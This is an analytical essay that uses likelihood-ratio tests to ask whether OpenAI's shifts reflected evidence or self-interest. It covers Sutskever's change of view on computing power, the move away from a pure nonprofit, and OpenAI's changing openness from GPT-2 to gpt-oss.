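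The reasons Altman and OpenAI gave for the project also had little to do with takeoff. People familiar with his thinking told Ludlow and colleagues that he feared a shortage of chips near the end of the decade. Metz and Mickle report in *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity* that he had cut the plan from trillions of dollars to hundreds of billions by September 2024. OpenAI told them its aims were American leadership, new industry and wide access to AI.

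In early 2025, Altman wrote that a fast takeoff seemed "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago", in an answer quoted on the blog of VIVE, a virtual-reality headset brand. By his own earlier argument, that should have made rapidly expanding computing power more worrying, but OpenAI kept expanding its computing power.

Someone whose strategy depended on avoiding an overhang would probably have explained why new factories would not create one. Altman may have done so privately, so a likelihood ratio of about 1/2 seems fair. The lack of a public explanation is evidence against the overhang argument being a reason OpenAI moved fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether Altman believed the argument, since people often believe several arguments for something they would have done anyway.

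### Conditions stated in advance

A lab can say beforehand what would change its mind. If the condition is specific, and the lab changes its position when the condition is met and not before, the reversal is much more likely to reflect a real change of belief. A useful condition is one that outsiders can check, such as a given score on a named safety test.

Altman's essay included a condition that was too vague to serve this purpose. He wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift "at some point", and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans. He did not say how large the shift would have to be or who would decide whether it had happened.

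In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis. He suggested that even if its leaders were trying to be honest, their profits might bias them toward waiting for a final proof that would never come. A vague condition allows this bias because the people who decide whether the condition has been met are the ones who would have to stop.

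Precise conditions can fail too. A lab may discover that it chose a bad measure, and would then be right to abandon the condition. It can also choose a condition that it knows it will meet, or rewrite an inconvenient one shortly before it applies. The date of any revision therefore matters as much as the stated reason for it.

### Forecasts that could fail

If a lab has changed its mind about the facts, it should expect different things to happen than it did before. It can show this by publishing a forecast with a probability and a date. Suppose a lab puts the chance of serious misuse of its new model within a year at 10%, while its critics put it at 50%. A year without serious misuse would favor the lab's estimate by a ratio of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), while an incident would favor the critics' estimate by a ratio of 5 (50% divided by 10%).

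These ratios concern whether the lab was right. Its willingness to publish a number that could embarrass it is some evidence that it was sincere, since people who privately expected trouble would have been more reluctant to publish one. A failed forecast does not show that the lab was lying, just as the loss of a well-inspected ship does not show that its owner was careless.

A lab can make many forecasts and remind people only of the successes. It can also predict things it controls, such as its own spending. Some forecasts are impossible to score because they prompt people to act. If companies build the factories Altman wanted and no chip shortage follows, he can say the factories prevented one, and a critic can say none was coming.

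### Disinterested observers

Good evidence should also persuade people who gain nothing from the conclusion. If independent researchers changed their minds at about the same time as a lab, self-interest is less likely to explain the lab's change, and even less likely if the conclusion hurt some of the people who accepted it.

Outside observers can also show that a mistake was avoidable. In a preliminary version of the housing study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers, who knew the property market but did not make their living from mortgage securities, did better with their own homes than the mortgage managers did with theirs. This suggests that some informed people avoided the managers' errors, which makes bad luck a less complete explanation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the lawyers may have known things about local markets that the managers did not.

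The same difficulty arises with AI labs. Outsiders may not change their minds because the lab has not shown them its evidence, and most people who know enough to judge have some stake in the question. Labs can also fund sympathetic researchers or quote only the experts who came to agree with them. In a large field, some experts will have changed their minds in any given direction, so an outsider should also count those who kept their view or moved the other way.

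### Accuracy about the past

People who changed their minds because of evidence can usually describe their old view fairly and say what was wrong with it, while those who want to hide a reversal have a motive to make the old view sound sillier than it was or deny that they held it. An outsider can compare the original statement with the later description and look for missing qualifications, changed dates or promises that are now described as hopes.

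Honest people also misremember. When Fridman asked about Musk's lawsuit, Altman said of OpenAI's early days that it was "hard to go back and really remember what it was like then". That is believable, and a good reason to rely on documents from the time. A single mistake in an interview should count for little, but one that the lab repeats after someone has corrected it, always in its own favor, should count for more. A lab with careful lawyers can pass this test by making accurate statements that leave out anything awkward.

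### Weighing the results

Suppose an outsider applies three of the tests to a reversal and starts with even odds that the lab updated. The evidence came well before the commercial need, which the outsider gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The lab ignores its stated reason in another case where it would be expensive, for a ratio of 1/2. Its leaders also misdescribe their old position, for a ratio of 1/4. If the three results are independent, the outsider can multiply:

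1 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

Odds of 3 to 8 are a probability of 3/11, or 27%. The figure looks precise, but it depends heavily on the inputs:

| Starting odds | Timing | Consistency | Accuracy about the past | Final odds | Probability of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/8 | 53% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 11% |
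| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/64 | 4% |

In the last two rows, the outsider doubles or halves every ratio. Few people could defend a ratio of 3 against someone who preferred 6 or 1.5, so an admirer of the lab could reach 75% and a critic 4%, both with correct arithmetic.

Multiplying is also wrong when the results share a cause. If ten newspapers quote the same leaked email, they supply one piece of evidence. Someone who gave each article a ratio of 1/2 and multiplied would conclude that the odds had fallen by a factor of 1,024.

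The lab's two failures in the example could be related in a similar way, perhaps because a careless communications team wrote both the sweeping reason and the inaccurate history. The outsider then has to estimate the probability of the second failure given the first. Suppose that, among labs that apply their reasons inconsistently, 50% of those that updated and 90% of those that did not also misdescribe the past. The second failure then has a ratio of 5/9 instead of 1/4, and the probability that the lab updated is 45% instead of 27%.

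The ratios also depend on which alternative the outsider compares with updating. A private record that matches the public reason is strong evidence against pretext but hardly any evidence against motivated belief, so a single figure for "not updating" can hide the most important uncertainty. Calculating the odds of updating against each alternative separately is safer.

Outsiders have preferences about the answer, and they can bias the result by choosing which tests to report or by adjusting the ratios after seeing the results. To guard against this, they can write down the ratios for all eight tests before examining the record, and ask someone who expects the opposite answer to do the same. If both sets of ratios lead to a similar probability, the conclusion probably depends more on the record than on who weighed it.

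## Computing power and OpenAI's move away from a pure nonprofit

Ilya Sutskever's change of mind about computing power is the best documented change of belief at a frontier lab. It is also the reason OpenAI gives for no longer being a pure nonprofit. The emails OpenAI published in 2024 include his view before and after the change, and he wrote them for colleagues rather than the public.

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the remaining problems in AI did not sound very hard. Sutskever disagreed. He thought the field lacked key ideas and that these came from top people. He considered large clusters of machines worth having, but said they "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell".

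By June 12, 2017, he was telling Musk and Brockman that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He asked for ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, within one or two months. In July he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying the GPUs would cost up to $12 million, and running them would cost $5–6 million over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, but had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

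Sutskever still believed that ideas mattered, and the July email lists several missing ones, such as how to build a system that is curious. But he now thought researchers would find them if they had machines fast enough to test them, just as physicists learn how the universe works once they have a big enough particle accelerator.

### Why large clusters became more useful

A lab with 100 machines can run 100 small experiments at once or one experiment 100 times as large. Until about 2017, the single large experiment rarely worked well. To train one network on many chips, engineers give each chip a share of the examples. Each chip calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips average their results before the next step. Averaging requires the chips to communicate, which takes time, and using too many examples in each step tended to make the finished network less accurate. Google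 could therefore try more ideas than a university, but it could not train a much larger network in the same time. Sutskever thought trying more ideas was not a great advantage.

In June 2017, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook showed in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* how to train an image-recognition network on 256 GPUs in one hour without losing accuracy. They used 32 times as many GPUs as a standard eight-GPU machine and finished about 29 times as fast. The paper came out four days before Sutskever's June update, and he cited it in July. He also cited a Google project that had used about 100 times the usual computing power to automatically design an image classifier, which normally takes researchers a lot of time.

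He combined these results with a rule of thumb, writing that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The largest network they will work on therefore depends on how much computing they can fit into about a week. A lab that could use 100 times as many chips on one run could explore networks that its rivals could not.

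OpenAI's own work on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, also suggested that progress depended on more computing power. In June 2017, a single experiment used thousands of processor cores, even though it involved very small networks and only a one-against-one version of the game. Adding machines still improved the results. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. That August, the bot beat the world's best players one-against-one. In 2018, OpenAI reported using 128,000 cores to train its five-player team, which beat the world champions the following year.

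This evidence was good but narrow. A bot can play as many games of Dota as its owner can pay for, but few real problems offer unlimited practice. Goyal and colleagues had shown that very large training runs were possible, but not that they would produce general intelligence. Sutskever relied on the history of the field and on extrapolation for that conclusion.

### How the forecasts of July 2017 turned out

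Sutskever's July email contains an unusual number of predictions that we can now check.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network | August 2017 | Wrong, and the problem persisted for years |
| Robotics is completely solved | July 2020 | Wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Neural networks did this, but years later |
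| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late |
| There are convincing chatbots, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| Deep learning hardware speeds up tenfold each year | 2021–2022 | Wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 |
| Developers find the algorithm for AGI by having AI agents compete in simulations | 2023–2025 at the earliest | Wrong about the method, and too early by Sutskever's later estimate |
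| AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | None | Unresolved, but probably too low |

The hardware forecast implied a speedup of at least 10,000 times in four years, but Nvidia's leading chip became only about eight times faster between 2017 and 2022. Labs made up part of the difference by buying far more chips, which helps explain why the $10 billion now looks low. OpenAI has committed to spending about five times that amount on compute in 2026 alone.

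In most of his errors, Sutskever expected success too soon. The forecasts suggest that he was sincere and badly overconfident. He was asking Musk for money, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", but promising a complete solution to adversarial examples within seven weeks would have been a poor way to mislead him, because Musk would soon have seen it fail. Sutskever was right that OpenAI's spending on hardware would have to keep growing very fast, which was the forecast that mattered most for its structure.

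### The scaling hypothesis after 2017

When Sutskever changed his mind, there was little systematic evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Much of it came later, a large part of it from OpenAI. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. The calculation showed how much computing power developers were willing to use but didn't measure what they gained from it.

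Kaplan and colleagues measured the gain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its "loss" is lower when it gives the actual next word a higher probability. They trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The formula let labs predict the return on their investment, but large improvements were very expensive. It also does not predict which abilities a model gains as its loss falls.

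OpenAI tested the trend with GPT-3 in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. The full model almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters did so only about half the time.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected this advice. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a lab with ten times as much compute to make its model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier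 Gopher, which was four times as large but had used about the same amount of compute. The correction changed how to divide compute between model size and data, but not the finding that more compute helps. It also showed that a good idea could help as much as a large increase in spending, which fits the view Sutskever had held in 2016.

### Whether people without a stake agreed

DeepMind's support is less independent than it looks, because its parent company, Google, owned more AI chips than almost anyone and had good reason to favor a theory that made them valuable. The same concern applies to Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose researchers reported in December 2017 that errors in translation, speech and image recognition fell predictably with more training data. Still, neither company needed to justify changing OpenAI's legal form.

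Academics had more to lose from the conclusion, since few universities can afford thousands of GPUs. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues examined more than 1,000 papers and found that progress depended heavily on increases in computing power. They considered this bad news because they thought the growth in cost was unsustainable. Academics who say computing power matters may hope for public money to buy it, but that is a weaker motive than owning a share in a lab.

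Fewer academics accepted that scaling would be enough. In a 2022 survey of 327 language researchers, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a good deal since then, and some of them may have changed their minds. But Sutskever's argument in his 2017 emails relied only on the weaker claim that computing power was necessary. He called fast computers "a necessary ingredient" and said that key ideas were still missing. People with and without a stake largely came to agree with him on that claim.

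### Sutskever's return to research

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had no product to sell. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, he described 2012–2020 as an age of research and 2020–2025 as an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", because the supply of training data was finite and models generalized "dramatically worse than people". He thought making everything 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what AI could do. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

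This view suited SSI, which had raised $3 billion and had far less computing power than the largest labs. If computing power decided the outcome, investors would have had little reason to fund it. Sutskever argued that the gap was smaller than it looked because other labs used much of their compute to serve customers. He added that the researchers behind the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, had used no more than 64 GPUs in any one experiment. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger labs had to divide their compute among many projects.

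However, self-interest doesn't fully explain how his views changed. OpenAI had far fewer machines than Google in both years, yet he stressed ideas in 2016 and hardware in 2017. His 2025 position was also milder than the phrase "age of research" suggests. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Continued progress at the large labs in 2026 therefore does not refute him.

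In July 2026, Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in SSI, which announced that it would increase its compute tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote in a post (quoted in Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). By August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

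This was not a reversal, because Sutskever had already told Patel that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas but would need more to build the very best system. The order of events fits that plan, but it would also fit a company that praised small experiments until it could afford large ones. Outsiders could see the investment but not the research that SSI considered ready. If SSI had published results before it began talking to Nvidia, they would have been better evidence that it was following the plan.

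### From computing power to a for-profit company

Even if Sutskever was right about compute, it did not follow that OpenAI needed shareholders. The argument has five premises, and only the first is about how AI works:

1. Building AGI requires computing power that costs billions of dollars.
2. OpenAI must build AGI itself in order to fulfill its mission.
3. Donors, governments and partners will not pay enough.
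4. Investors will pay enough if they can expect a return.
5. OpenAI can accept their money without giving up the mission.

The second premise reflects a choice of strategy. A nonprofit that studied safety on smaller models or advised governments would not have needed billions of dollars. The founders wanted to compete with Google because they thought whoever built AGI first would shape what came after. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that, with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

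The founders had some evidence for the third premise. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although it had announced $1 billion in commitments. Musk said in November 2017 that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far. If so, other donors had given at most about $19 million by then and gave more than $70 million later. Donors were still willing to give tens of millions, but the founders were talking about $10 billion. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments".

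The founders considered other sources of money too. Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and the founders explored selling a new cryptocurrency. In 2016, Microsoft had offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman's July 2017 plan ended with a "government project" at an unspecified date. Sutskever's comparison with particle accelerators also weakens the case for needing investors, because European governments paid for the largest one. But that accelerator took 14 years from approval to first operation, and OpenAI's founders did not think they had that long.

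Judging by the cost of its later models, OpenAI probably could have stayed a pure nonprofit until about 2020, but not much longer if it wanted to remain at the frontier. Lambda, a cloud computing company, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost about $4.6 million at its prices. If the final run was a tenth of research spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, all the computing for GPT-3 would have cost about $46 million. The nonprofit, which raised $135 million in total, could perhaps have afforded that once. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At the same ratio, all the computing for GPT-4 would have cost more than $1 billion, far more than the nonprofit could have afforded.

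### Brockman's journal and his stake

The founders also had personal reasons to want a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers obtained Greg Brockman's private journal for the lawsuit and questioned him about it at the trial in May 2026. In one entry, he considered whether to accept Musk as leader and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates the entry to 2017, while Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates it to August 21, 2018. The 2017 date is more likely because Musk had left OpenAI by February 2018, so by that August the founders were no longer deciding whether he should run it.

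Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion, testified that he had not put any of his own money into OpenAI (Newsday, 2026). In September 2026, Forbes estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion (Park, 2026, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*). These sums are poor evidence of what tempted him in 2017, because OpenAI was then a small nonprofit and nobody could have counted on them. The journal entry is better evidence, since it shows that he was already thinking about a billion dollars. Even a 5% chance of that would have been worth $50 million on average, compared with the $275,000 salary that OpenAI paid its founding team in 2016.

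Brockman also held stakes in Cerebras and CoreWeave, two suppliers of computing power that made deals with OpenAI. He testified that he took part in discussions of those deals and believed he had disclosed his stakes to a board member. The stakes would have given him a reason to favor spending on computing power, but they could have influenced the 2017 decisions only if he already held them then.

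In his entries from November 6, 2017, Brockman considered what the founders should tell Musk, who wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. After breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

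OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk "cherry-picks" from the journal in his court filing, and it prints longer passages. The added context helps Brockman in places. In the same notes, Sutskever calls his preference for a company weak and says that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman ranks a company first among his options, but he puts a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, ahead of quitting. OpenAI explains the line about lying as a reason for refusing Musk's terms, and says the founders never accepted them. Someone planning to deceive Musk would have had less reason to worry about making a false promise.

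Other parts of the context are less helpful to OpenAI. Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew about this preference. OpenAI chose the additional passages and Musk's lawyers chose theirs, so each selection favors the side that made it.

The most revealing statement about money is in an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017. They wrote that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions", and that they hadn't objected earlier to Musk's demand for control because they had thought their shares were good enough. They called that attitude wrong and offered to give up their equity if it would help them work with Musk. The offer risked little in the middle of a negotiation,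 but the admission gave Musk grounds to distrust them. The admission is therefore strong evidence that money affected their judgment about who should control the company, though it doesn't show that money persuaded them to believe in large clusters.

### The eight tests applied to both claims

The timing supports the claim about compute. Sutskever's view changed as the results from Facebook and the Dota project arrived, before OpenAI had raised any money from investors. But the for-profit idea was older than this evidence. In May 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would receive "startup-like compensation if it works", and that November Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI also wasn't about to run out of money when it acted. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, Altman told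 Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth, and OpenAI announced the capped-profit company three months later. Sensible managers raise money before they need it, so this is only weak evidence against OpenAI's stated reason.

The belief about compute is very unlikely to have been a pretext, because Sutskever argued for it at length in private to people who understood the subject. The private record also confirms that the founders believed they needed capital. But the public explanation for the company left out Brockman's hopes of wealth and the struggle over control.

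The two claims also differ in how welcome they were. Learning that success required a fortune in hardware was bad news for a nonprofit with 600 GPUs. The 2016 belief that talented people mattered more had been comfortable, since recruiting was OpenAI's main strength. Founding a company, by contrast, offered the founders a chance to become rich.

OpenAI acted consistently on its belief in compute, buying or renting as much as it could. But the need for capital only partly explains its structure. The price of chips explains why investors received shares, but not why founders who had invested nothing did. Recruitment explains some of that. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp" (compensation), and its 2019 announcement mentioned the cost of talented staff as well as computing. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (A Constantin,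 2026) reports on a December 2026 memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure.

That memo is weak evidence about the founders' motives in 2017, when OpenAI had no product to sell.

In 2016, nobody at OpenAI had said what would change their minds about compute, although Sutskever had treated the speed of computers as an open question. The founders came closer to setting a condition for remaining a nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, they decided in late 2017 to try raising money as a nonprofit for a time and see what they could achieve. They did not say how much would be enough, so donors could not have known what it would take to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

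Spending on compute rose even faster than Sutskever expected, which supports his belief in its importance. It also supports the prediction that OpenAI would outgrow its donors, but nobody can observe how much they would have given if OpenAI had kept asking. The belief about compute has more disinterested support, because academics with no shares in a lab came to accept it, whereas almost everyone who discussed OpenAI's structure in 2017, including Musk, stood to gain shares or control.

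OpenAI's later accounts of these events are mostly accurate, with one exaggeration. In 2024 OpenAI said it had realized in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year". But in July 2017 Sutskever estimated in an email that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total, and in November Brockman wrote in his notes that the upper limit for 2018 was $150 million. Exponential growth would soon have turned such sums into billions a year, but the phrase appears in an email that Musk sent in December 2018. OpenAI's 2026 account is closer to the record, since it says only that OpenAI would eventually need to raise $10 billion.

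Judging by these tests, evidence explains Sutskever's belief about compute much better than self-interest does. The move to a for-profit probably had more than one cause. Brockman's ranking suggests that he and Sutskever would have stayed in a nonprofit, somewhat reluctantly, if donors had supplied the billions, so the need for capital mattered. That need would still have pushed them toward investors if neither had hoped to become rich. But they might have bargained harder over control from the start, or kept a smaller share for themselves.

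## OpenAI's turn against open publication, and its partial return

A lab can share a model's code, its weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify the model), or a paper that explains how the lab built it. OpenAI stopped sharing these at different times. In 2025 it released weights again but did not resume explaining how it built its best models.

### What the founders said in public and in private

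In its launch statement of December 2015, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", promised to share any patents with the world, and mentioned no exceptions.

That October, Altman had already told Musk in private that a safety board would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In a November email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

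Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and sent him a blog post that made the case. Sutskever summarized its argument for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one.

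Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that, because it helped with recruitment, sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the near future and perhaps for somewhat longer. Musk replied, "Yup." The GitHub user sdan (2024) transcribed Sutskever's full email.

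That May, Google's policy staff seemed worried that OpenAI would campaign against closed AI. Brockman told Musk he would reassure them that OpenAI didn't mind others keeping their work proprietary and "may even generate revenue ourselves one day".

OpenAI's public statements then moved partway toward its private ones. On a mission page probably from 2017 (it mentions a staff of 60), OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit." But it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private for safety reasons. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

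By 2018, attentive readers of OpenAI's website knew that it planned to publish less for safety reasons. Nothing on the website suggested that it might do so to stay ahead of competitors, although the founders had heard that argument. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left for Tesla, told Musk that open research by an underfunded OpenAI might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever and said it was exactly right. The published emails do not show that the message influenced the Charter.

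### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for releasing only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and then released larger versions in stages. In a follow-up six months after the first release, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model that November.

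Some critics called the initial refusal a publicity stunt. OpenAI could use the publicity, since it was a month away from announcing a company that could take investors' money. But it later gave away the whole model, which is what we would expect if it had been worried about misuse and became less worried over the following months.

OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access through an online service. When it announced the service, it gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models: revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused them. OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Altman told Musk that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars and that Microsoft offered them "with the least compromise", and Musk advised him to "at least change the name".

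The GPT-4 report of March 2023 went further by leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed this to both competition and safety.

| Model | Detailed technical paper | Weights | OpenAI's reason for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | In stages, ending with the full model | Fear of misuse |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | No | Revenue, the cost of running the model, and control of misuse |
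| GPT-4 (2023) | No | No | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss (2025) | In part | Yes | Demand from developers |

In his interview with Vincent, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping details of GPT-4 secret. GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He also conceded that if more people could study the models, outsiders would learn more about them and so help to make them safer.

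Sutskever gave competition as the main reason for withholding GPT-4's details. But when he told Vincent "we were wrong" about openness, he explained the change of policy that GPT-4 represented only on safety grounds, arguing that it makes no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI.

Vincent also asked about legal liability, since companies that had trained models on copyrighted material were facing lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for the same reason it did not disclose the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material.

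### What changed between 2016 and 2023

When Sutskever said "we were wrong", he had believed for at least seven years that very powerful AI should not be open. He may have been speaking for colleagues who had once disagreed, or simplifying for a reporter. But his 2016 email describes a plan to be open at first and less open later, not a position he later found to be mistaken.

OpenAI now presents its history roughly as one in which its beliefs stayed the same but its circumstances changed, because AI had come closer. In a March 2024 blog post responding to Musk's lawsuit, it quoted the 2016 email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as evidence that he had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

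The email supports OpenAI against Musk, but it fits the events of 2023 less well. Sutskever had planned for OpenAI to become less open as AI became dangerous, yet when OpenAI became more secretive, he said danger was not the main reason. His plan also did not include protecting a lead over competitors, and OpenAI had publicly promised not to keep secrets for private benefit. OpenAI could argue that staying ahead served its mission rather than its investors, but Sutskever did not make that argument to Vincent and instead called the secrecy "a maturation of the field".

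OpenAI's quotation in the blog post also stops just before the words about recruitment, although the post includes the full email. Critics have emphasized those words. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* called openness "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". Musk had written that the "whole point" of the December 2015 launch announcement was "to attract top talent", and he acknowledged in his draft that the pay would be low compared with other offers.

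OpenAI's announcement could be true even if it helped attract recruits, and the company did publish papers and free software for years. The stronger criticism is that it did not tell its first recruits how long the openness might last. Someone who turned down a better-paid job in January 2016 to do open research would have wanted to know that the research director considered the policy temporary. People who joined after the Charter had been warned that OpenAI might publish less for safety reasons, but not that it might do so because of competition.

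The blogger Stephen Downes, commenting on Vincent's article, thought closing the models made "business sense" rather than "safety sense". An email from the year before partly supports him. On October 1, 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI, a company known for open models, or anyone else did. He wrote that the release would discourage similar ones and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog.

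*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes texts Sutskever sent that same year, complaining that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then a senior executive, saw a chance to set standards and reduce competition, but objected to rushing out a model just because Stability AI was about to release one.

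Sutskever could have believed, without contradiction, that capabilities already two years old were safe to share and that GPT-4 was not. But in these messages, he and Altman discussed open models as a way to weaken a rival, and OpenAI never released the model Altman had proposed. Sutskever's belief about safety seems to have changed little between 2016 and 2023, but by 2023 OpenAI had more competitors and publicly justified secrecy on grounds of competition as well as safety, where it had earlier cited only safety.

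Musk's side is open to much the same criticism. One of his lawyers told the jury in May 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced models, Musk said, "No, but it will," as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

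### DeepSeek and the return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tasks, with open weights and a detailed paper. Eleven days later, answering questions on Reddit, Altman said he favored releasing weights and publishing research, and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", AFP reported. According to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), he also said that he was speaking personally, that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view", and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. He admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

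By the spring OpenAI was planning an open model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained that developers wanted models they could customize, run on their own machines and use without sending their data elsewhere. On August 5, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since GPT-2, partly to compete with China. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself.

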